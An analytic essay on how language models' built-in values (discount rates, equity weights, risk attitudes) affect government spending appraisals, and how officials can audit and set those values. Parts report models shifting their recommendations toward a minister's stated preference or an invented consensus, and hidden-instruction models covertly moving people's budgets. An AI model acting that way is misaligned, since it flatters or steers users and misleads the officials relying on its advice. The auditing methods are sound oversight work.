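Everyday benefits raise the same problem, and they appear in far more appraisals than deaths do. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences. On average, the models required €4.56 to wait an extra hour for an appointment, €6.98 to walk an extra five kilometres and €14.67 to wait an extra hour for a food delivery. Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more than Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek.

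Time saved is often the main benefit of a road project, so such differences could matter. Suppose the roads' £20 million a year in benefits comes from saving two million hours, valued at £10 each. A model that valued an hour at £5 would estimate the roads' benefits at £62 million instead of £125 million. However, the payment for one annoying wait is a poor substitute for an official value of travel time, which has to cover many kinds of journey and traveller.

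Models may also decide without adding up benefits. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models tested on medical dilemmas with conflicting ethical principles chose justice more often than any other principle. They mostly treated justice as giving everyone an equal share, and less often as giving more to patients with greater need. Either approach could lead to a different recommendation from a health appraisal that maximizes total health improvement. If a draft recommends equal funding for every clinic, a reviewer should check whether the model found that equal funding does the most good or just defaulted to equal shares.

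### From a model's leaning to a person's budget

A model's priorities can affect spending even when a person makes the final allocation. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2024), people divided a budget among four areas of government, showed their allocation to a language model for feedback, discussed it, and then submitted a final version. Each person used one of three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made one liberal and another conservative, and the third had no political instructions.

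People's budgets moved towards the leaning of the model they had talked to, even when that leaning conflicted with their original preferences. Controlling for demographics did not significantly change the result. According to Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's summary of the experiment, people were largely unaware of the influence, and those who knew more about AI were less affected, but still affected.

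Even a small effect could matter. If Spanish officials moved the pension share a tenth of the way from its actual level to the average that the four models proposed, they would shift more than $10 billion a year.

The experiment does not show that a model's ordinary defaults have this effect, because the researchers deliberately created the political leanings. The version without them refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test. The participants were not budget officials, who must defend their figures to colleagues and ministers. But GPT-3.5 was much less capable than the models officials now use, and a better-informed model may be more persuasive.

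No one seems to have repeated the budget task with current models. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán list the effect of model-written budgets on people's preferences as a question for future work. An experiment with officials could also have them start from a model's draft. Fisher and colleagues' participants wrote their own budgets before seeing the model's comments, so they had a position to compare the comments with. An official who starts from a draft has no such record, and might find it harder to notice which priorities came from the model.

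## How to audit a whole appraisal drafted by a model

A real appraisal contains a discount rate, a treatment of inequality, an attitude to risk and dozens of forecasts, and any of them can decide the recommendation. Nobody seems to have published an audit of a complete appraisal drafted by a language model. The nearest benchmarks test other skills. *PolicyLLM* (2026) measures how well models understand American and Chinese public policy, and *POLIS-Bench* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks don't adequately cover reasoning about norms and competing values. An auditor therefore has to combine methods that researchers have tested separately, mostly on small choices. Nobody has validated the combination, though a department could do so by planting known errors in a set of appraisals and counting how many its auditors find.

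The auditor first checks the numbers in the draft, which requires only a spreadsheet. The auditor then reruns the task, changing one feature at a time, and finally works out which values would explain the model's recommendations. These last two steps require the original brief and the same version of the model.

### Checking the numbers

The auditor lists every value in the draft, with its source, the source's date, and whether the figure is adjusted for inflation. The auditor also lists what the draft omits, because a draft that doesn't break down who benefits has probably given every pound the same weight.

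The auditor then recomputes the totals. A yearly benefit and a present value are enough to work out which discount rate the model used, whatever rate appears in the text. For the flood wall, which yields £7 million a year for 30 years, common choices lead to these totals:

| Present value of the wall's benefits | Calculation behind it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £210.0m | No discounting | Yearly benefits simply added up |
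| £156.8m | 2% | New Zealand's rate, or the American rate revoked in 2025 |
| £141.3m | 3%, first benefit today | A different timing convention |
| £137.2m | 3%, first benefit in a year | Britain's current rate |
| £128.7m | 3.5% | Britain's rate until October 2026 |
| £107.6m | 5% | Inflation of 2% added to the 3% rate |
| £86.9m | 7% | American estimate of the return on private capital |
| £59.7m | 3%, ten years only | An appraisal period that is too short |

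If a draft quotes 3% but values the wall at £128.7 million, the model has updated the rate in the text but not in the arithmetic. This mistake would be easy to make because the February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* tells officials to multiply costs and benefits by a table of discount factors based on the old rate. A model could take the new rate from a news report and the factors from that table.

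A second model can help with these checks, but its approval means little on matters of judgement. The Regulatory Policy Committee has considered training AI on its past opinions to improve the AI's drafts of new ones. The committee doesn't know whether this would make the analysis more rigorous or only make the drafts imitate its house style better.

### Changing one feature at a time

The auditor next gives the model the original brief 20 times and records what it recommends. They then change one feature and run the brief another 20 times. With the two £100 million options, a model that follows current British guidance should respond as follows:

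| Change to the brief | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Name no country, then Britain, then New Zealand | 3% for Britain; 2% for New Zealand, with a test at 8% |
| Supply a discount rate of 3%, then 6% | Wall at 3%, roads at 6% |
| Shorten the wall's life from 30 years to 20 | Switch from the wall to the roads |
| Make the wall's beneficiaries 20% richer | Switch to the roads if the department uses equity weights, otherwise no change |
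| Make the wall's benefits uncertain, with taxpayers sharing a risk unrelated to the economy | No change |
| List the wall first, then second | No change |

The version with no country reveals the model's default. If that is 7%, naming the country may be enough to correct it.

Specifying the discount rate in the brief helps to locate a problem. If a model recommends the wall at both 3% and 6%, it isn't basing its recommendation on the rate. If it responds correctly to both rates but recommends the roads when the brief omits the rate, it can do the calculation but uses a high rate by default. The department can fix that by putting the official rate in the brief.

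Small differences between versions mean little, because when a model is close to indifferent, two sets of 20 runs can differ by about 30 percentage points through chance alone. If the model chooses the wall 12 times in one version and 8 times in the other, its support for the wall has not clearly changed.

### Working out the implied discount rate

Reruns show whether the discount rate affects the recommendation, but measuring the rate requires a graded set of choices. The auditor can keep the roads as they are and vary the wall's yearly benefit. The two options have equal present value at a rate r when:

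wall's yearly benefit = £20 million × (1 − (1 + r)^−7) ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−30)

This gives six pairs with crossover rates from 2% to 7%. A model should choose the wall whenever its own discount rate is below the crossover rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor asks for a recommendation 20 times per pair and gets these results:

| Crossover rate | Wall's yearly benefit | Times the wall wins | Wins predicted by the fitted curve |
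|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £5.78m | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3% | £6.36m | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4% | £6.94m | 4 | 3.7 |
| 5% | £7.53m | 11 | 11.8 |
| 6% | £8.11m | 18 | 18.0 |
| 7% | £8.69m | 20 | 19.7 |

The implied rate is the crossover rate at which the wall would win half the time. It wins 20% of the runs at 4% and 55% at 5%, so a straight line between those points gives:

4 + (50 − 20) ÷ (55 − 20) = 4.9%

With only 20 runs per pair, the standard errors are 11 percentage points for the 55% and 9 for the 20%. The implied rate therefore has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 4.3% to 5.4%.

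A logit curve gives a more precise answer because it uses all six pairs:

share choosing the wall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(c − r)))

Here c is the crossover rate and r is the implied rate, both in per cent, and β measures how sharply the choices change around r. The best fit gives r = 4.8% and β = 1.9. The standard error of r is 0.16 percentage points, which gives a range of about 4.5% to 5.1%. By either method, the model's implied rate is well above Britain's 3%.

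The shape of the results matters as well as the midpoint. With a β of 1.9, the wall's share rises from a quarter to three quarters as the crossover rate goes from 4.2% to 5.4%. Such a rise may mean that the model has one rate and applies it unevenly. But a model that used 3.5% in half its runs and 7% in the rest would choose the wall about half the time at 4%, 5% and 6%, and the fitted curve would give an intermediate rate that the model never used. If the wall's share stays flat over a range of crossover rates like this, the auditor should read the drafts and sort them by the rate they contain.

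If a very consistent model chooses the wall in no runs at 4% and in all 20 at 5%, the curve becomes infinitely steep, and the auditor can conclude only that the rate lies between 4% and 5%. More pairs with crossover rates in that range would narrow it down.

The standard errors cover random variation between runs of one prompt, but not the effect of rewording it. Suppose five wordings of the brief gave implied rates of 3.9%, 4.4%, 4.8%, 5.3% and 5.6%. The average would still be 4.8%, but its standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, nearly twice as large as with a single wording.

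Three details of the brief can distort the result:

- The brief should specify that the forecasts already include a correction for optimism. A model that quietly took 10% off the wall's benefits and discounted at 3.7% would look as if it discounted at 5%.
- It should describe both projects as carrying ordinary risks. The official 3% includes 1% for systematic risk, so a model could reasonably use 2% for benefits that the brief calls certain.
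- It should include one pair with a very high crossover rate. The roads repay their cost in five years and the wall takes more than eleven in all six pairs, so a model that looked only at the payback period would always choose the roads. If the wall yields £14.5 million a year, the crossover rate is 20%, and no plausible social discount rate favours the roads.

Each run should also produce the kind of document the department will use.

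### Equity weights and risk

The same design can measure inequality aversion (ε). Both options now pay out this year. One gives £10 million to households on £20,000, and the other gives the same amount or more to households of the same size on £40,000. The second sum takes six values in turn, each making the two options equally good at the ε shown in brackets: £10 million (0), £14.1 million (0.5), £20 million (1), £28.3 million (1.5), £40 million (2) and £56.6 million (2.5).

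If the richer households' option won 0, 1, 4, 11, 18 and 20 times, the logit curve would give an ε of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with the 1.3 in the February Green Book. A test of this size couldn't distinguish 1.3 from the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommended to HM Treasury, but the difference would rarely change a decision.

To measure the model's attitude to risk, the auditor can offer it a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of £50 million or £150 million, again all paid this year. Sure amounts of £105 million, £100 million, £95 million, £90 million, £85 million and £80 million correspond to risk premiums from −5% to 20%. The same pattern of wins for the gamble would imply a premium of 9%. The right premium is almost zero for a risk that all taxpayers share and that is unrelated to the economy, so the set needs a sure amount above £100 million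 to keep the right answer from falling at the edge of the range.

The auditor has to vary the three values separately because one choice can't determine three unknowns. If the wall's beneficiaries are 20% richer and its benefits are uncertain, a model should choose the wall when:

yearly benefit × 30-year multiplier × (1 ÷ 1.2)^ε × (1 − risk premium) > £20 million × 7-year multiplier

In the pair with a 5% crossover rate, the wall's benefits are worth £147.6 million at a 3% discount rate and the roads' £124.6 million. If the model still chose the roads, the cause could be a discount rate above 5%, an ε above 0.93, a risk premium above 16%, or a smaller departure on all three. The choice is also ambiguous if the brief leaves out who benefits, because the model may assume that people behind flood walls own expensive houses. A brief that tests the discount rate should therefore specify that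 both options help people with the same incomes and carry the same risk.

Once the auditor has the three values, they can check whether the model combines them. If the model has a discount rate of 3% and an ε of 1.3, and the wall's beneficiaries are 20% richer, it should reduce the wall's £147.6 million to £116.4 million and choose the roads. If it chooses the wall, it may be dropping the equity weight when it has several things to consider at once. Separate tests would miss this error, which is most likely to occur in a complete appraisal.

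### Common failures and their signs

A draft can quote the right discount rate and then recommend an option for other reasons. The auditor can look for a recommendation that implies a rate far from the quoted one, or one that stays the same when the rate is changed. This can be acceptable, because British guidance lets unpriced effects outweigh the ranking by present value. But it is a mistake if the draft names no such effect, because a minister would then believe that the calculation supports the advice.

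HM Treasury changed the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, so an appraisal that cites an earlier version needs checking even if its discount rate is right. Mismatched assumptions about economic growth are harder to spot. Freeman and Groom found that some departments forecast benefits using growth assumptions that didn't match the 2% built into the old discount rate. An auditor should compare the growth rate used to forecast benefits with the one built into the discount rate.

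Models may also discount public projects at a private rate of return. Typical signs are a rate of 7% or more and terms such as "hurdle rate" or "weighted average cost of capital", a company's average cost of raising money from lenders and shareholders. If a project is privately financed, though, two rates can properly appear in its appraisal. The private partner uses a market rate to set the yearly charge it wants from the government, and the department uses the Green Book rate to work out what those charges are worth today.

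If equity weights are missing, the auditor should add the beneficiaries' incomes to the brief and check whether the model then applies weights. A model might instead try to help a poor region by using a lower discount rate there, which favours projects with late benefits regardless of who receives them. Freeman and Groom advise against regional discount rates and would account for income differences through equity weights.

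Double counting of risk is hard to see because each step looks reasonable. The 1% for systematic risk in the official rate already takes about an eighth off the wall's benefits and 4% off the roads'. If a model makes the same deductions from the yearly benefits and then discounts at the full official rate of 3%, the wall's lead falls from nearly £13 million to about £0.1 million. An auditor can spot this by looking for phrases such as "risk-adjusted benefits" or "certainty equivalent" alongside the full rate, though correcting forecasts for optimism is not double counting.

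The recommendation may also follow what the user seems to want. To test for this, the auditor can run a neutral brief, one that says the minister prefers the wall, and one that says the minister prefers the roads. The auditor can use the six pairs to measure the effect. If the implied rate fell from 4.8% to 3.9% when the brief said the minister preferred the wall, the hint would have the same effect as cutting the discount rate by 0.9 percentage points.

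The closest evidence on how a minister's preference might affect a model's appraisal comes from *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026), which tested four models on the results of well-known policy studies. On questions with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 72% with a plain prompt to 34%, about what guessing would achieve, when the prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A minister's preference might have a smaller effect because it isn't a claim about evidence, but officials often include both a preference and a claim about evidence in a brief.

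### Wrong values and wrong facts

A model can use every official value and still recommend the wrong option because it is mistaken about what a policy does. Such errors may lean in a political direction. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. Given a description of the setting, the models predicted whether one thing had raised another, lowered it, or had no significant effect or mixed effects on it. In 1,056 cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of markets would expect different answers. For example, they may disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring.

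In 878 of these cases, the published result agreed with either the supporters of intervention or the supporters of markets. The models were right 70% of the time on the pro-intervention results and 60% on the pro-market ones. Seventeen models were more accurate on the pro-intervention results, and the gap hardly shrank when the researchers compared findings of similar difficulty. The gap was 20 percentage points in healthcare, 15 in welfare and redistribution, and only 1 in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on the pro-market results.

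Ideology may be only part of the explanation. The evidence favoured the interventionist side in 58% of the 878 cases, and when the models' predictions matched either side, they matched the interventionist side 59.5% of the time. A politically neutral forecaster who had learned how often each side is right would also do better on the pro-intervention findings. Either way, forecasts for health and welfare programmes deserve an auditor's closest check, especially where the published evidence is disappointing.

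Models also apply results from one place to another too readily. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models a finding from one study and asked them to predict the result of a comparable study elsewhere. In one example, the finding was about insurance subsidies in a Chinese province and the prediction was about a subsidised insurance exchange in America. Average accuracy was 75% overall but 44% when the two studies had different results, about 12 percentage points lower than on the same cases without the example. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got 81% of those cases right. Appraisals often rely on a pilot in another city, so a reviewer should ask what evidence the draft gives that the pilot's result will hold in the new place.

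Across the benchmark's tasks, the models were right only 19% of the time when a study had found no significant effect. This may be the most expensive error for a government, since a programme that does nothing still costs money. A model that rarely predicts "no effect" will credit such a programme with benefits it doesn't have, and changing the discount rate won't remove them.

Repeating the question does little to catch factual errors. In Yanjie He's tests, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. One study in the set found that fining parents who collected their children late from day care made them come late more often. The models got this result right 39% of the time. If a model makes the same recommendation twenty times, it probably has a stable default, but the repetition is poor evidence that the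 forecast behind the recommendation is correct.

How a department words its prompt can matter more. Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians lowered their accuracy from 81% to 69%, while asking them to reason step by step raised it to 96%. GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time across all the prompts, so newer models may have few problems with famous studies. A new policy is a harder test because it has no published result that a model could have learned.

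An auditor can find out whether a recommendation rests on a value or a fact by correcting them one at a time. Suppose a draft discounts at 3.5% and forecasts benefits of £5.5 million a year for the wall, when the evidence supports £7 million.

| Correction | Wall | Roads | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £101.2m | £122.3m | Roads |
| Discount rate only | £107.8m | £124.6m | Roads |
| Forecast only | £128.7m | £122.3m | Wall |
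| Both | £137.2m | £124.6m | Wall |

The discount rate is out of date, but the forecast produced the wrong recommendation. A reviewer who corrected only the rate would have left the advice unchanged.

Published cost estimates can differ in the same way. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok how many hours a company would need to comply with new rules. For a Californian rule on risk assessments, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. Rinehart takes the models' generally higher figures as a sign that official estimates are too low, but nobody had measured the hours, so the models' estimates could equally be too high.

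Rinehart discounted ten years of costs at 2%, which he called the federal rate, although President Trump had ordered the budget office in January to revoke the guidance that set it. An auditor would be right to flag this, but the choice of rate affects the total less than the estimate of hours does. For a cost that stays the same each year for ten years, raising the rate from 2% to 7% lowers the total by only 22%, while the estimates of first-year hours range from below the official figure to almost five times that figure.

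## How to set the values deliberately

The easiest way to correct an unwanted default is to replace it with a stated value. A department can also move the arithmetic into a fixed spreadsheet, make the model list its assumptions or ask for missing ones, or train a preference into the model. The more complex remedies are harder to check and update.

### Numbers in the brief

Models follow a stated number more reliably than a stated attitude. In the $100 patience test by Fish and colleagues, models that were told which interest rate the user wanted chose correctly at least 94% of the time. When Mazyaki and colleagues told GPT-4o only to be future-oriented, it tended to discount the future more.

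An attitude can also affect decisions to which it should be irrelevant. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. With no instruction about risk, the models' bids averaged 2.67 below that value. Telling them to be risk averse widened the shortfall to 4.71, and telling them to seek risk made Claude bid 8.40 too much. Telling them to be risk neutral, with the example of paying $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, narrowed the shortfall to 1.82. But the same instruction made models play worse in another task, based on a procedure for matching people to places such as schools.

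*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) suggests a reason. In its experiment, a model chose between a fund tracking the American stock market and US government bonds. Telling the model to be more risk averse did make it more cautious, but such instructions also activate unrelated concepts inside a model and are hard to use for small, graded changes.

A brief should therefore turn each value into a step in the calculation. "Be cautious about risk" leaves the model to decide how cautious to be, while "make no deduction for risk beyond the discount rate" does not. An instruction for a British appraisal in December 2026 might read:

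> Appraise these options for the UK government, using HM Treasury's Green Book as revised on 28 October 2026. Put all amounts in today's prices and discount them at 3% a year for the first 30 years, then at the rates in the revised guidance. Do not use a special discount rate for health or social insurance unless I tell you to. Show the totals without equity weights, then with them. The weight is (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3, with incomes adjusted for household size. Use expected values, corrected for optimism. The 3% already includes an allowance for systematic risk, so make no further deduction for it. Describe separately any large loss that could fall on a small group. Use official values for travel time and prevented deaths. If any value or rate is missing, ask me for it instead of choosing one yourself.

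The ε of 1.3 comes from the February edition. HM Treasury describes the October revision as a change to its approach to discounting, which suggests that 1.3 still applies. But Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25, so anyone adapting this instruction should confirm the figure first.

The line about special rates matters for the flood wall. Freeman and Groom proposed a 1.5% rate for social insurance, meaning projects that pay off most when the whole country is in trouble. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body for actuaries, interprets this category more broadly and lists flood defences as an example in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026). A model that adopted the broader interpretation would value the wall's benefits at £168 million instead of £137 million.

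Written instructions go out of date. For nearly eight weeks before the Treasury revised the Green Book on 28 October, a model searching the web could find a discount rate of 3% in a Treasury statement that Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and 3.5% in the guidance still in force. A template with only the instruction "use the Green Book rate" could have produced either. If the template names the edition, a later reader can see which rate the department meant and when to replace the template.

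Long conversations can also weaken an instruction. Jordan Ascher warns in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that a model may gradually treat a user's premises as established background. If an official says, twenty messages into a discussion, that the town "can't wait decades for results", the model may start to favour early benefits even though the brief still specifies 3%. Starting the final appraisal in a new session, with the full brief, removes that influence.

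### Spreadsheets, tables and questions

A fixed spreadsheet or program prevents the model from discounting at a different rate from the one stated in its appraisal. The model fills in the yearly costs and benefits, and the department's formulas convert them to present values. Officials need to check those formulas only once. This also meets a condition Ascher sets for using models in rulemaking, that verifying the output should take less effort than doing the work from scratch.

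However, the spreadsheet can still produce a wrong total if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the model raises the flood wall's annual benefits of £7 million by 2% a year for inflation, and the spreadsheet then discounts them at 3%, a rate meant for amounts without inflation. The total comes to £181 million instead of £137 million, even though every formula is correct. The model can also make a value judgement before using the spreadsheet, by leaving out a group of beneficiaries or an option.

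A required table of assumptions makes omitted values easier to see. Each row should give a value, its source, the source's date, and whether the value came from the brief, official guidance or the model itself. The table should have a row for equity weights even if the draft doesn't use any, so that a minister can see that none were applied.

A model can write the table after reaching its conclusion and cite respectable sources for numbers it never used. The department can prevent this for the main values by having the spreadsheet read them directly from the table. Somebody still has to check the sources, since models can cite a real document for a figure that isn't in it.

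If the brief doesn't name a country, the model should ask. The answer could decide which of the two £100 million options it recommends, since the flood wall is the better option at Britain's 3% discount rate and the worse one at the 7% in American guidance. But models generally do as they are told, as Ascher observes, and may not add missing context on their own, so the instruction to ask has to be explicit.

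Too many questions would make the tool tiresome, and officials might start approving whatever the model suggested. A sensible limit is to ask only when the answer could change the ranking. If one option costs less and delivers more benefit in every year, for example, the discount rate doesn't matter. The model also can't rely on questions when nobody is there to answer them, such as when it reviews thousands of existing regulations overnight. A department running such a review knows which government it belongs to and can set the values once at the start.

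### Training a preference in

Researchers can also change a model's preferences by adjusting its internal activations, an approach between instruction and training. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, responded to risky choices. It used the results to find adjustments intended to make the model more or less willing to gamble. The evaluation used four gambles from classic research on human risk-taking, which are very different from a spending appraisal.

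Training changes the model's weights, so the new preference persists without any instruction. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, toward two chosen values of β, the measure of risk aversion from their main experiment. The untrained model had a β of about 0.009. The targets were 0.0045, about half that, and 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral.

For every pair of portfolios in the training set, the researchers calculated how much better one was than the other under the target β. They multiplied this difference by a constant to set a target gap between the model's scores for answers A and B. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the actual gap closer to the target gap. It also penalised the model for favouring one answer position, for giving an answer other than A or B, and for changing its relative scores when a clearly worse third portfolio appeared.

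Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models on pairs not used in training. In the last three rows, 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Untrained | Target β of 0.0001 | Target β of 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Treats identical portfolios equally | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Unaffected by a worse third option | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Rankings are transitive | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

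The match is very close, though not quite as close as the paper claims. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their own standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) put both targets outside. The differences are too small to matter in practice. For example, the untrained model's β makes a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20% worth a sure return of 5.7%, and a riskier one with 16% and 35% worth 2.6%, so the safer one ranks higher. With the β measured after training towards 0.0045, they are worth 8.0% and 9.7%, so the riskier one ranks higher, as it would at exactly 0.0045.

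Training towards the higher target also made a worse third option affect the model's choices more than before. An earlier version of the training, without most of the extra penalties, hit both values of β equally well but scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on that measure. A department that checked only its model's attitude to risk would have missed this problem.

Buchanan and Foster's experiment had models choose between two portfolios by answering with a single token. It leaves open whether a preference persists when a model reasons at length, receives a fuller brief or deals with something other than portfolios. It also didn't test whether the training carried over to written advice. There is reason to doubt that it would, since Fish, Sosa and Murthy found that models' choices in lotteries didn't predict how risky their advice was. Buchanan and Foster also report no results for the trained models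 with differently worded questions. This matters because presenting the options as a compact list cut the untrained model's β from 0.009 to 0.0002, nearly as much as training it to be risk neutral did.

Even if the training did carry over, it would suit public appraisal poorly. The right deduction for risk depends on who bears it, so one fixed attitude to risk would be wrong for some projects. The values also change, and correcting a number in a brief takes seconds, while the two training runs took about one hour and two and a half hours. A trained preference also doesn't appear in the prompt, so a reviewer couldn't find it by reading the instructions. Training makes more sense for general habits, such as asking for a missing discount rate, than for setting the rate itself.

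### What a model should do when nobody has chosen

Developers still have to decide what a model should do when a department's brief doesn't specify a value. The model could use the relevant government's official values. This would make appraisals comparable, and Parliament or a court could question whoever set each number.

Official values are themselves contested. CETEx told the British review that pure time preference should be zero, while Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Heal, Kaufman and Millner, 2023) cites a survey in which experts' preferred discount rates implied present values for a payoff 100 years away that differed by a factor of 500,000. That is about the difference between discounting at 0% and at 14%.

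A model that used official values everywhere could also entrench them. Freeman and Groom used a survey of stakeholders and other countries' guidelines as evidence for the new British rate, which the Treasury will review every five years. If people draft their submissions to the next review with models that treat 3% as correct, some of the apparent support for 3% will merely reflect the last decision. Foreign guidelines drafted with such models would add to the effect.

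Defenders of official values can reply that somebody has to choose the default, and that officials are accountable to voters for their choice. American voters can remove an administration that brings back a 7% discount rate, but they have no such power over a company whose staff think 2% is more ethical. The company's choice would also affect appraisals in many countries at once.

This reply is convincing for a government's own appraisals, but much weaker for a charity, an opposition party or an academic, who may be using the model to argue that the government's values are wrong. For them, a model should identify the official figure as official and help them argue for a different one.

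Showing results under several values avoids having to choose one. Ascher similarly recommends that models used in rulemaking canvass competing schools of thought by default. But the choice of values to show is also a judgement. The flood wall beats the roads at discount rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, but if the rates shown are 3%, 5% and 7%, it loses at the higher two. A range wide enough to include every expert's view would often support any conclusion.

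The most cautious default is for the model to rank the options only after somebody supplies the values. This keeps the model from making a moral choice for the user, but many users won't know what inequality aversion is and may type in the first number the model gives. This default also withholds useful advice when the ranking doesn't depend on the missing value.

When the government is known and the appraisal is for that government, the model should base its main result on the official values. When the government is unknown, the model can report where the ranking changes, for example that the wall is better at any discount rate below about 4.1%, and ask which rate applies. It needs to withhold a ranking only if nobody can say which rate applies and the plausible rates fall on both sides of that threshold.

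### One discount rate or a range

Freeman and Groom would go further than making the official rate the main result. They want to end sensitivity analysis on the discount rate and show ministers the undiscounted benefits for each year instead.

For the two £100 million options, that yearly profile would show the roads producing £20 million of benefits a year until year 7 and the wall producing £7 million a year until year 30. A minister would see that £161 million of the wall's benefits arrive after the roads' benefits end. The profile wouldn't show that the ranking reverses at a discount rate of 4.1%.

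Heal and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that economists should stop looking for the "right" rate for the distant future and work out how to handle irreconcilable disagreement. Economists can do this without giving decision makers a long list of results. One method the paper discusses uses repeated voting to settle on the median opinion about pure time preference. In the expert survey it cites, the median was 0.5%, the same as the British figure. Another method gives weight to every generation's preferences and produces a rate lower than any of the individual rates it combines.

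The actuaries' position is easier to reconcile with a single rate. The IFoA wants scenario analysis and stress tests for projects that could transform the economy, and wants policymakers to see which generations bear the costs and risks. The tests concern facts about the future, such as whether growth is slow or a technology fails, so an official can run them without changing how much the future counts. Freeman and Groom also think the largest projects need a detailed welfare analysis instead of a standard rate.

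The remaining dispute is whether a minister deciding on an ordinary project should be told that another discount rate would change the answer. Freeman and Groom's approach makes it harder for a department to pick a convenient rate. Publishing the crossover rate beside the official result would preserve most of that protection, because the crossover rate is calculated from the projected costs and benefits, so the department has no range to choose. It would also help with model-written drafts. If the prose strongly favours the roads, but readers can see that they are the better option only at rates above 4.1%, they have a reason to ask what else influenced the recommendation.

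### Disclosure and procurement

In 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order directing American agencies to buy AI that is "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking", as Government Executive reports. The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts for language models.

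An appraisal that ranks options always relies on some values, so neutrality in this sense can't mean having none. Applying income weights by default might look ideological to an administration that has removed them from federal guidance, but leaving them out is also a judgement. The exception for judgements that users request or can see offers a practical solution. If an official writes the discount rate and weights into the brief, the values are clearly the agency's. A preference that a developer has trained into the model without telling anyone is much harder to defend.

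Stated values should also help an agency defend its decisions in court. Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, told a panel in July 2026 that judges look for "a rational and supportable connection" between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. An agency can explain that it used 3% and 7% because a White House circular requires them, but it would struggle to explain a 5% rate that a model happened to put in a draft.

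Existing disclosure duties mostly apply to tools, not to individual appraisals. American agencies publish lists of their uses of AI, but these lists don't show which regulations a model helped to write or what discount rate it used. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The standard could well cover a dedicated appraisal tool, but it might not cover an ordinary chat assistant that an official uses to draft one business case.

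A department can publish the brief, the dated model version and the table of assumptions with each appraisal. Its contract can also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model version, so that officials have time to rerun their tests on the new version before using it to draft anything for a minister.
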